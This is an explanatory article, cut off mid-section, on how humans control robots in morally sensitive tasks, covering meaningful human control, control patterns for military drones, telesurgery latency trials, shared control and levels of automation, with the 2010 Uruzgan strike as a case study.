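# How humans control robots in morally sensitive work, from direct operation to set-and-forget instruction

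## What control over a robot means, and what makes a task morally sensitive

Human control of robots covers every way people direct what a robot does, from steering a machine by joystick to giving it a plan and waiting for it to return. Engineers and psychologists study these arrangements in human-robot interaction. Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats joined them after 2013, when campaigners began to demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, and people now demand the same for surgical robots and self-driving cars. A control pattern is a reusable arrangement of who directs a robot, when, and by what kind of instruction. Which pattern suits a task depends a good deal on what the robot could do to people while doing it, and that can be hard to foresee even for a simple job without weapons.

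### A drone over a village

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) sorts human control of military robots into five patterns. The paper, from a Dutch defence research institute and the University of New South Wales, describes an operator at a base who needs aerial photographs of a village, which the drone must fly low to take. The operator draws a route that avoids the village's sacred buildings, but a funeral procession may come down the road under that route, and the drone has no instructions about funerals.

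The operator is making moral decisions even though nobody is shooting at anyone. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, which include bodily safety, privacy, freedom and equality. The effect may be immediate, or it may come several steps later, when somebody else acts on the result. Choosing not to act can be a moral decision, and so can passing the choice to another person. By that definition, the operator made several moral decisions before take-off: to fly low, which gives better pictures but disturbs the villagers more; to keep clear of the sacred buildings; and to leave everything else to the drone.

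A morally sensitive task is one in which decisions of this kind arise. This definition is broad, because almost anything a robot does near people affects something they value, and it sets no threshold below which the effect stops mattering. That has to be judged from context. For example, flying low over mourners raises a moral question that flying low over an empty field does not. The 2023 chapter recommends taking soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians through a scenario, including the ways it could go wrong, and marking the points where one value has to give way to another. A group doing this for the village might well think of funerals, but it might also miss something else.

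### Making a decision and carrying one out

People often make a decision long before it takes effect. In a 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues use three naval weapons to show what this means for machines. A guided torpedo strikes a target that the crew chose before launch, and few people would say that the torpedo decided anything. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, so its owners have described the target without choosing the particular vessel. An unmanned ship ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat has more latitude, because "threat" is so open to interpretation. Van Diggelen and colleagues see a spectrum with no clear boundary, and leave it to expert judgement whether a given machine has real freedom in interpreting its orders.

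Here, a machine "makes" a moral decision when its processing determines something that affects human values and that no person has decided beforehand. Some philosophers would object to saying that a machine decides anything. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, holds that present systems are not agents and merely execute processes. Even if that is right, we can still distinguish what a person decided beforehand from what was left to the machine's processing.

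When the drone flies around the sacred buildings, it carries out the operator's decision. It also does so when it climbs above the procession because the operator has forbidden low flight over civilians, although its software must first detect the people below. An order to avoid "disrespectful" flying would be different, since the software would have to determine what counts as disrespectful, much as the unmanned ship has to determine what counts as a threat. The case is more awkward if the operator never thought of funerals and the drone holds its course, because neither of them has made a moral decision about the mourners.

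### What, when and by whom

An operator could avoid that gap by watching the flight live, giving the drone a different kind of instruction, or sharing the job with colleagues. Van Diggelen and colleagues organize such options into three design choices about what the human controls, when control takes place, and who does the controlling. The human may control the robot's actions, its goal, or a joint activity between human and robot. Control may take place before the task, during it, or, in teaming, only when human and robot need to coordinate. The controller may be one human, several humans, or humans and machines together. With three options for each choice, there are 27 possible combinations.

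They regard all 27 combinations as viable but work out only five. One they set aside is lane assist in a car, where driver and vehicle both turn the steering wheel in real time. Another is the control station from which one person directs a ship or an aircraft by setting waypoints and thresholds, which is a way of controlling a goal in real time. They concede that their selection may look somewhat arbitrary, but argue that the five represent the most significant classes of military system in the debate over human control. That is a fair reason for a military paper, but it is less helpful for cars, since the five leave out something as ordinary as lane assist.

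The options also have no sharp boundaries between them. "Fly along this line" names an action, while "photograph every street" is closer to a goal because it leaves the robot's planner to work out the route. Prior control may happen minutes or years before the task. The table therefore shows five points in a larger range of possibilities.

| Pattern | What the human controls | When | Who controls | Mental state it demands |
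|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time control | The robot's actions | During the task | One human | Situation awareness: an accurate grasp of what is happening around the robot now and what will happen shortly |
| 2. Distributed real-time control | The robot's actions | During the task | Several humans | Distributed situation awareness: each person may hold a part of the picture, but the group must hold all of it |
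| 3. Prior control | The robot's actions | Before the task | One human | Anticipatory awareness: an accurate grasp, beforehand, of the morally important situations the robot may meet |
| 4. Goal-based control | The robot's goal | Before the task | One human | Anticipatory awareness, plus system understanding: knowing how the robot turns a goal into actions well enough to predict its behaviour |
| 5. Human-machine teaming | A joint activity | When coordination is needed | Humans and machines | Justified team trust: well-founded confidence that human and robot will do the right things, pursue the right goals and coordinate when necessary |

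All of these mental states have a moral part. Van Diggelen and colleagues borrow from the psychologist James Rest the idea that a morally aware person sees which actions are possible, whom each would affect, and how those people would regard the effect on their welfare. An operator who knows the drone's exact altitude, battery level and heading but mistakes the procession for ordinary traffic lacks situation awareness in this sense.

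Real-time control covers two jobs. In direct operation, the human commands the robot's movements or individual actions. In supervision, the robot acts by itself while the human watches and can approve, correct or stop it. Van Diggelen and colleagues count both as real-time control because the human acts on current information and the robot responds at once. The boundary is not entirely clear even in their paper, where a supervisor who steps in when necessary belongs to pattern 1, but a supervisor who sets waypoints belongs to one of the combinations left out. The two jobs need separate treatment because operating a robot is very different for the human from watching one.

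"Set-and-forget" is similarly broad. It means prior control in which the human gets no feedback and cannot intervene while the robot works. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply the term to both patterns 3 and 4. It therefore covers action-level instruction, such as an exact route, which leaves the robot little or no choice, and goal-based instruction, such as "photograph the village", which leaves it a good deal of choice.

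The numbers 1 to 5 stand for rising difficulty of design, of testing and of saying who is responsible. Van Diggelen and colleagues call no pattern superior in itself, but they want a compelling reason before anyone moves to a higher one. A higher number does not necessarily mean that the human does less. The five-pattern scheme has no dimension for the amount of human involvement, which is why joystick control and watch-keeping are in the same pattern. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 research papers on robots and autonomy and found that 238 used the word "autonomy" only as a label. Among the 235 that stated or implied a definition, by far the most common meaning was the absence of a human operator. The paper's own taxonomy separates how far the human stays out of the robot's operation from how much goal-directed work the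 robot does, and it treats human involvement before the robot starts separately. More work by the robot need not mean less by the human, since a person may be busy directing a drone swarm that is itself doing a great deal.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes another way to classify control, using a set of policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons. Under "boxed" autonomy a human confines the system to an operational box, under "denied" autonomy a fail-safe human controls every critical event, and under "supervised" autonomy humans monitor the system at all times and intervene when required. These policies describe the limits on a robot more than how humans instruct it, and they can be combined with the five patterns. The village drone, for example, could fly a planned route within an operational box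 while a human supervises it.

### When control is meaningful

The operator who sent the drone off with a route has some control over it, but not necessarily the kind meant by "meaningful human control". According to Wood, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, and he said only briefly what it required. A workable definition is control good enough that informed humans make the morally important decisions and can answer for them. A 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues is stricter. It requires that people be able to make all the moral decisions, with enough time, information and situation awareness to do so, and that machines make none, though machines may carry out what people decided earlier.

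Having a human present does not guarantee meaningful control. Someone "in the loop" may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from cases like these in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, considers an F-16 that has to attack a military compound with GPS-guided bombs. The post questions whether even a pilot's direct control of the weapon is meaningful, though most people expect it to be.

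Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Phobias and potent drugs violate the first requirement, and brainwashing violates the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expand the "mechanism" to include the machine as well as the person, and derive two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

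Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. The test is whether its behaviour would have changed to match if the facts or the reasons had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A system can give good results and still fail this test. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a drone that avoids places of worship by steering around a list of map coordinates will fly over a barn where villagers have begun to worship, because it responds to the coordinates and not to the reason for them. However, the "system" includes the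 people around the machine, so an operator who hears about the barn and changes the list would correct the problem.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly when the crash comes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. They all mean well, but the condition is not met because no one person has both kinds of understanding. In the village case, someone must know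 that the drone cannot recognise a funeral and must also expect to answer to the mourners.

An action can meet both conditions and still be wrong. For example, a commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but use it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad reasons, and the commander is clearly to blame.

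### Why the term is disputed

Hardly anyone in this literature argues that humans should have no control, but writers disagree widely about what the phrase "meaningful human control" adds. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report complaints that it is ill-defined and gives designers no concrete guidance. Calvert finds that attempts to apply it are diverging. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, calls it "a loaded political concept" and argues for looking at control exercised earlier in a weapon's life, such as when a campaign planner authorises its use in a certain area.

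Wood makes the sharpest complaint, that some definitions of meaningful control are "bans in disguise". If meaningful control requires a human to oversee the machine while it operates, no fully autonomous system can ever meet that requirement, and the definition settles the debate about such systems in advance. He argues that limits set beforehand can be enough. Against the tracking condition, he describes an office thermostat that senses its owner's body temperature and adjusts the room to suit. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, and the thermostat lowers the heat even though a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat has failed to respond to an important moral reason, but Wood holds that the owner controlled it throughout and had been forgetful.

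The objection applies to the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it, because the colleague's health is surely a relevant reason in the circumstances. Defenders of tracking have some room to reply, since the condition requires only sufficient responsiveness and the reasons can be those of some relevant human. The objection also leads to a different verdict on the village. For van Diggelen and colleagues, an operator who failed to foresee the procession had faulty anticipatory awareness and may have lost meaningful control of the drone. By Wood's reasoning, that operator kept control but neglected a duty. Wood and van Diggelen's group can both blame the operator, but they disagree over whether the arrangement itself was defective, which matters to whoever has to approve the next flight.

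Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises another problem for tracking. The condition requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance, but reasons do not always favour a single course. There may be no common scale for weighing complete photographs against the privacy of a funeral. If so, there is no single correct behaviour even for a drone that responds perfectly to reasons, so somebody has to choose.

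Hussein Abbass, who helped write the five-pattern scheme, has since co-written *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which proposes replacing meaningful human control with command, in the military sense of stating an intent and trusting subordinates to find the means. The paper calls meaningful human control limiting, arguing that it assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micro-manage them. That criticism applies to versions that require human involvement at every step, but not to the five-pattern scheme, in which an operator can give a goal, lose contact for hours and still have meaningful control. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has also changed its wording, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Wood considers a new label for much the same idea.

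### Measures for comparing the patterns

The scheme's central claim is that control is meaningful only if the humans have enough mental capacity to exercise it and the robot's behaviour in its surroundings is predictable enough. This gives two measures for comparing patterns: operator workload and predictability. The ability to intervene is a necessary third measure, because a person who has spare capacity and can roughly predict what the robot will do may still be unable to stop it.

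Operator workload is the attention and effort a human needs to control the robot. It includes effort before the task, since writing precise instructions for every contingency can take longer than the task itself. For the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with dog-shaped robots in virtual reality, searching for victims and suspects after an explosion in a block of flats. Several of the soldiers said that they valued meaningful control but did not want it to create more work, such as having to approve many of the robot's activities. The researchers responded by adding a limit on communication to their design requirements. These remarks came from a few people at an early stage of design, and nobody measured the workload, but they do show that soldiers may resist a safeguard that seems sensible in principle.

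Predictability is how well the human can foresee what the robot will do and what it will encounter. For example, the operator of a drone on a fixed route can predict its movements well, but not what will happen in the village below. Predictability also depends on the person, because people who work with a system for a long time get better at anticipating its responses.

The ability to intervene means being able to notice a problem, judge it and change the robot's action before harm is done. Wood explains that military usage sorts systems by a person's formal power to intervene. A person in the loop has a direct role in the system's decisions, a person on the loop can override the system at any time, and a person off the loop cannot guide or stop it after launch. Formal power is not enough if the person can't use it in time. If the operator sees the procession on the screen only as the drone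 passes over it, the override button still works, but it is too late to use it. The 2023 chapter gives the example of a car that hands control to its driver without warning in a difficult situation on the highway. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to act, but is blamed for a fault in the design. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that the responsibility we place on a person should match that person's ability and authority to control the system.

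Improving a control pattern on one measure can make it worse on another. Asking the human for approval more often gives them more chances to intervene but also more work. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out in the 2023 chapter that deciding earlier leaves time to think, but the decision then rests on older information. They prefer to settle as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keep real-time control for last-minute changes, which requires the link to the robot to still work when those changes are needed.

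## Direct operation by one person or a crew

In direct operation, a person watches the robot's camera feed and moves a stick or handle to control its movements. This is how soldiers fly small reconnaissance drones and how surgeons operate surgical robots from a console. A person chooses each movement at the moment it matters, which makes direct operation seem the natural choice for morally sensitive work. But the operator relies on several pieces of equipment, and a fault in any of them can leave the operator in charge of a robot without knowing what it is doing.

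### The control loop

Suppose the operator from the village example flies the drone by hand. The camera films part of the village, and a radio link carries the pictures to a screen. The operator works out from the pictures that the people on the road are mourners, decides the drone should climb, and pushes the stick. The link carries the command back, the drone climbs, and the next pictures show the operator whether it has climbed far enough. This loop repeats throughout the flight. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect the robot in this pattern to follow its instructions exactly, so all the moral judgement has to come from the human.

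The drone's operator first loses information at the camera. A camera pointing straight down shows a strip of ground 2h·tan(θ/2) wide, where h is the drone's height and θ is the lens's angle of view. From 100 metres up, a ten-degree lens shows a strip about 17 metres wide. That view may be detailed enough to show what people are carrying, but it leaves out most of the road. A wider lens shows the whole funeral procession, but the mourners appear as dots. The operator also can't hear the singing, from which anyone standing in the village would know what was going on.

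A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers three metres during a link delay of 0.3 seconds, on top of the distance it covers while the operator thinks. If the link fails altogether, the drone may hover, land or fly home, for example. Somebody must choose that response before take-off, so even direct operation includes a little prior control.

Direct operation also requires the operator's constant attention. In *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues (2026) describe a prostate operation in which the surgeon spent 196 minutes at the console. A tired operator may still steer quite well while noticing less and less on the screen.

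### What delay does to the operator's hand

Surgeons have measured delay with particular care because they want to operate on patients in other cities. Without delay, the time T that people take to move a hand or tool to a target roughly follows Fitts's law, T = a + b·log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b depend on the person and the tool. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review by Rayman and colleagues on how delay affects this movement. Small delays barely change the approach time. With longer delays, the tool swings back and forth around the target because the operator is correcting an error that appeared on the screen late and has already changed.

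In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of delay when the target is moving. Most earlier experiments had used a stationary target, although a patient's organs move with every breath. The 34 participants included medical students, junior doctors, surgeons trained in keyhole surgery, and five senior surgeons who had used robots. They used a surgical robot to do four tasks on a platform that slid from side to side twelve times a minute, with delays of up to 300 milliseconds (ms). The delay included both network delay and the time needed to encode and decode the video.

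| Task | No delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put forceps into nine holes in order, one hand | 18.8 s | 23.3 s | 23.9 s | 27.9 s |
| Pass a rope along, both hands | 39.6 s | 44.9 s | 47.5 s | 53.8 s |
| Move five sticks, one hand | 27.2 s | 32.1 s | 34.1 s | 42.3 s |
| Move six rings from hand to hand | 40.7 s | 47.0 s | 51.2 s | 58.7 s |

Even a 70 ms delay slowed people down on every task. The difference between 70 and 100 ms was not statistically significant, but the difference between 100 and 150 ms was. At 150 ms, the nine-hole task took about nine seconds longer than with no delay. That is about sixty times the delay itself, so the delay evidently slowed participants many times during the task. Mistakes increased less steadily, with a steep rise between 200 and 300 ms. Nankaku and colleagues suggest that surgeons may have limited their mistakes by accepting slower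 and longer movements.

They conclude that a delay of 100 ms or less may be acceptable. They base this partly on a comparison in which senior surgeons working with a 100 ms delay were about as fast as students and junior doctors working with none. That is a rather generous standard, because a patient who was promised an expert may not be content with one who works at a beginner's pace. Only five senior surgeons took part, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Everyone also met the delays in increasing order, so practice may have hidden part of the effect of the longer ones.

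Other researchers have accepted much longer delays. Nankaku and colleagues list limits of 200, 250, 300 and 500 ms from experiments with stationary targets. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes tests between two Canadian cities in which delay had no pronounced effect below 400 ms and the tolerable maximum was about 600 ms. Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks, since moving a pin is easier than stitching tissue. Practice also matters. *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System "NeuRobot" in Neurosurgery* describes a small trial in 2009 in which operators facing a 700 ms delay averaged 157 seconds on their first attempt at a task and 99 seconds on their second.

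In a 2026 letter, *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues argue that enthusiasm for remote surgery has run ahead of the evidence. They regard delays under 200 ms as ideal and 200 to 320 ms as perhaps manageable, and they note that hardly anyone has validated the software that predicts the surgeon's movements to compensate for delay. The acceptable delay for other robots depends on the task. A delay that ruins a stitch makes little difference to a drone crew that spends several minutes deciding whether the people in a car are armed.

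### Operating on patients in other cities

In 2001, surgeons in New York removed a gallbladder from a patient in Strasbourg with a delay of about 150 ms. For more than twenty years afterwards, the clinical evidence was mostly case reports and small series without comparison groups. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 patients who had prostate or kidney operations performed by surgeons 450 to 2,200 kilometres away. The surgeons completed all 18 operations remotely, and four patients had minor complications such as fever. The network delay averaged 38 ms. Video encoding added about 20 ms and the display another 21, for a total of roughly 80. This total is under the limit Nankaku and colleagues suggested, but much closer to it than the network delay alone.

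The first randomised trial, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. It assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to a remote surgeon or to one in the same hospital, using the same type of robot. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, with average network delays of 20 to 48 ms. An operation counted as a success if it went to plan, with no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ and no switch to another method. The researchers found it very unlikely that remote surgery reduced the probability of success by more than ten percentage points. The operation succeeded for all 32 patients who actually had remote surgery and for 30 of the 31 who had local surgery. The one failure occurred when equipment crushed a cable before the patient was under anaesthetic.

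Complications, blood loss and early recovery did not differ significantly. The remote surgeons reported a lower workload, 29 against 48 on a standard questionnaire, but they knew which kind of operation they were doing, and Wang and colleagues warn that this may have biased their answers. The surgical teams also judged the success of their own operations, using criteria set beforehand, and some of the authors work for the robot's manufacturer. The sample was small, and 32 operations without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 9 percent. The trial is good evidence that very experienced surgeons with dedicated lines can do this work. No link broke during the trial, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one does.

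Artifon and colleagues report on five patients in São Paulo whose surgeons operated from about five kilometres away over the hospitals' ordinary wired network, with a delay of around 12 ms. Near the end of the prostate operation, a cable beside the patient came loose and cut off the surgeon's control. A second surgeon, standing by in the operating room, took over and finished the last ten minutes without harm to the patient. The long-distance network worked throughout, so monitoring it alone would have missed the fault. One of the other patients had a complication that required an extra day in hospital, and no patient died or needed another operation within 30 days.

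Surgeons are now beginning to operate over longer distances, though in far fewer cases. Artifon and colleagues cite a series by Aldousari and colleagues of 11 operations across four countries, at up to 7,000 kilometres, with delays of 46 to 167 ms and no adverse events. The London Clinic (2026) announced the first British case in March, with the patient in Gibraltar, 2,400 kilometres from the surgeon. Thubron's *London doctor carries out remote robot surgery on cancer patient* gives the delay as 60 ms. In October, a surgeon in Florida removed the prostate of a man in another hospital 35 miles away. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) describes it as the first such operation between two hospitals in the United States. It was part of a study that had already included nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Angola. In both Gibraltar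 and Florida, a surgeon or team at the patient's hospital was ready to step in and did not depend on the link.

### When human and machine steer together

Some robots help steer while a person operates them. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, call this shared control, meaning that a human and an AI system control the same machine in real time through the same interface. Lane assist is an example, though van Diggelen's five patterns leave it out. A phone that suggests a destination doesn't count, because it cannot turn the wheel.

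There are two ways to turn two commands into one. The machine can combine them, in the simplest case as a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

Here u is the command that the motors receive, and α is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. The machine can also select one command and discard the other, so that α is either 0 or 1. Among the 55 systems that Cimolino and Graham surveyed, all eight surgical ones combine the commands, for instance by filtering the tremor out of a surgeon's hand movements. The surgeon still chooses where to cut. Three of the nine mobility aids select one command, so they sometimes replace the user's command with their own.

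One of their examples is a powered wheelchair whose user pushes the joystick towards traffic. The software treats this as a mistake and follows the pavement instead. This could save the life of someone with poor control of their hands, but it would infuriate someone who had seen a gap and wanted to cross. The chair's designers decided in advance that safety would outweigh the user's freedom in such cases, even though the user appears to be in control. It makes a considerable difference whether the user can switch the help off.

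A person's sense of control can also be misleading. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that stimulates the forearm muscles so that the wearer can catch a falling ruler faster than anyone could unaided. At full speed, the hand closes before the wearer has noticed the ruler fall, and the wearer may not feel in control. The researchers therefore delayed the device slightly, which let people improve their reaction times while still feeling that the catch was their own. A surgeon or driver who reports feeling fully in control may therefore misjudge how much the machine contributed, so an investigator would need a record of both the person's commands and the machine's.

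### Sharing the work among a crew

One person can fly a quadcopter over a village, but a large armed drone needs more attention than one person can give. A pilot and a sensor operator sit together to operate the MQ-9 Reaper, which the US Air Force uses for surveillance and air strikes, from a ground control station that can be anywhere in the world. A mission coordinator oversees the operation, and an intelligence analyst helps interpret the images. Van Diggelen and colleagues use this as the standard example of distributed real-time control.

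The pattern requires distributed situation awareness. The pilot may know the weather and the fuel state, while the analyst knows who lives in a house. Sharing the job reduces each person's workload but adds the work of communicating. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that the Reaper's design supports this awareness through trained operators, real-time control, a reliable satellite link, and video sharp enough to check for civilians near a target.

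Their condition should also require that the information reach the person who decides, in time and in words strong enough to change the decision. If the analyst has noticed a child but the person who authorises the strike has not heard about it, the group has the information in some sense, but it cannot inform the decision.

### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan soldiers were operating near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A drone flown by a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles from the village. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, the ground commander suspected the vehicles carried fighters and ordered an airstrike, and US helicopters fired on them. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian, as Geographical Imaginations'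 *Under Afghan Skies (1)* recounts. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's official release, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

The drone was an MQ-1 Predator, not a Reaper. The attack came from an Army Kiowa, a helicopter with its crew on board, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident*. That makes the case a better test of human control than a drone strike would have been. People steered the camera, interpreted the pictures, gave the order and fired the weapons.

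Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes him calling their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". Two children had been seen among the vehicles before the strike, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that McHale also found that poorly functioning command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

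So the equipment had at least partly done what van Diggelen and colleagues ask of it. Somebody had seen signs of civilians in time, but the control loop broke down between seeing and deciding, among people who expected to find an attacking force. Working in real time may have added to the problem. *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes the commander of an AC-130 gunship, another aircraft over the area, warning at 5:31 in the morning that he could stay only five more minutes unless he had a fire mission. People who control events as they happen have the latest information but may have very little time to question it.

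The strike refutes the strongest version of the idea that direct operation is the morally safest pattern, in which having people in control at every step is enough to protect civilians. A weaker version could still be true, because one strike cannot show how often crews get such decisions right, or whether an autonomous weapon would have done better that morning. A machine programmed to attack convoys heading towards friendly troops might have killed the same people sooner. Van Diggelen and colleagues could also reply that the group lacked distributed situation awareness, so its control was never meaningful in their sense. That reply is consistent, but it means that nobody can certify a drone as being under meaningful control from its design alone, because control also depends on how the crew perform on the day.

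### Who answers for a decision made by many people

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say that any of them is responsible for the result, because each did only a part and may have had good reason to rely on the others. The group can be wide. In its statement on Uruzgan, the US Air Force (2010) mentioned failures of communication and decision-making among ground and air units, special operations forces and joint operations centres inside Afghanistan, as well as the drone crew.

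The ground commander had the authority to order the strike but relied on false information. The crew in Nevada were watching the vehicles but did not give the order, and the helicopter crew attacked what others had told them was a threat. The case comes close to failing Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since each person can truthfully say that someone else had the information or authority they lacked.

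Individuals can still be held responsible when several people share the work. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, punished six US officers and asked the Air Force to look further into the Predator crew's actions, according to the Los Angeles Times. Investigators can find several people partly at fault, and this is easier in a military hierarchy because there is a record of who commanded whom. But since an investigation comes after the strike, the useful safeguard beforehand is to name one person who must be told of every sign of civilians and has the power to stop the attack.

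### Harm to the crew

Direct operation also exposes operators to the results of their actions. A drone crew may watch someone for a long time, kill that person, see the result in detail, and then drive home to their families. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014) and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the rates usually reported for troops returning from deployment.

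In *Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft*, Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of US Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of manned aircraft. The two groups had similar rates of mental health problems after adjustment for differences such as age and past deployments. These records probably miss some cases, because pilots may avoid asking for help for fear of being grounded. The evidence supports neither the popular picture that drone crews are uniquely traumatised nor the opposite one that killing through a screen leaves them unaffected. Clinical diagnoses are also a crude measure of moral distress, since a person can regret a strike for years without being ill.

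### Better screens, training and procedures

Defenders of direct operation can fairly reply that most of these faults can be fixed. In São Paulo, one display at the surgeon's site showed the view inside the patient, camera feeds from both rooms and the state of the connection, a sensible remedy for a narrow view. Participants in the 2009 trial finished the delayed tasks faster with practice, and a rehearsed handover worked when the cable came loose. After Uruzgan, McChrystal ordered a broad review of counterinsurgency training and asked the Air Force to consider changing how it trained drone crews.

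The remedies work better against some faults than others. Engineers can shorten a delay only so far, since light in an optical fibre takes about 28 ms to travel 2,800 kilometres and back. A sharper picture would have helped little in Uruzgan if the crew were inclined to explain away what they saw. For that problem, it seems more promising to train people to look for evidence against their first impression and to require that reports of children go straight to whoever can order the strike.

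Surgery has the most convincing procedure, which is to have a second person at the patient's side who can take over, but this is expensive. Artifon and colleagues consider a bedside surgeon who can finish the operation alone an absolute requirement. Remote surgery is meant to help hospitals that lack specialists, which are the least likely to have such a surgeon to spare.

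## Supervising a robot that acts by itself

Under supervision, the village drone would follow the road on autopilot, and the operator would only watch the pictures. This removes most of the work of direct operation and lets one person supervise several machines, which is usually why an organisation wants it. But the operator's influence is reduced to a few judgements, which may come after an hour of nothing happening.

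### Approving an action or vetoing it

The drone could hover at the edge of the village until the operator approves the next part of the route, or it could show the operator that part and fly it unless the operator objects. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" partly because it hides this difference. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because of a distraction or a broken link, a drone that needs approval stays where it is, while one subject only to a veto flies on.

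Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put both arrangements on a scale of ten levels of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale in 2000:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The machine offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The machine narrows the options to a few |
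| 4 | The machine suggests one option |
| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The machine gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | The machine acts and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | The machine acts and informs the human only if its program selects that |
| 10 | The machine decides and acts without regard to the human |

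At level 5 the machine acts only if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes. In the 1978 version of level 6, the machine informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The 2000 version requires only a restricted time for the veto, which might be two minutes or half a second.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also applied the scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type of automation" for the stage that a machine supports and "level of automation" for how control is divided between human and machine. A system can have different levels at different stages. Suppose the drone's software labels everything that moves on the ground, and the operator then approves each part of the route. The choice of action is at level 5, but the analysis is almost entirely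 automatic. If the software mislabels the funeral procession as ordinary traffic, the operator may therefore approve a low pass over the mourners.

In one pattern from the 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues, the supervisor only monitors whether the machine keeps away from morally sensitive tasks. This is less work than approving every action, but it still depends on the supervisor recognising such a task when one comes up.

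### When a veto is real

A veto is real only if there is time to use it. The supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do, the link has to transmit the command, and the robot has to stop or turn away, all in less than the time available:

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_transmit + t_stop < t_harm

Here t_harm runs from the first visible sign of the problem to the harm itself.

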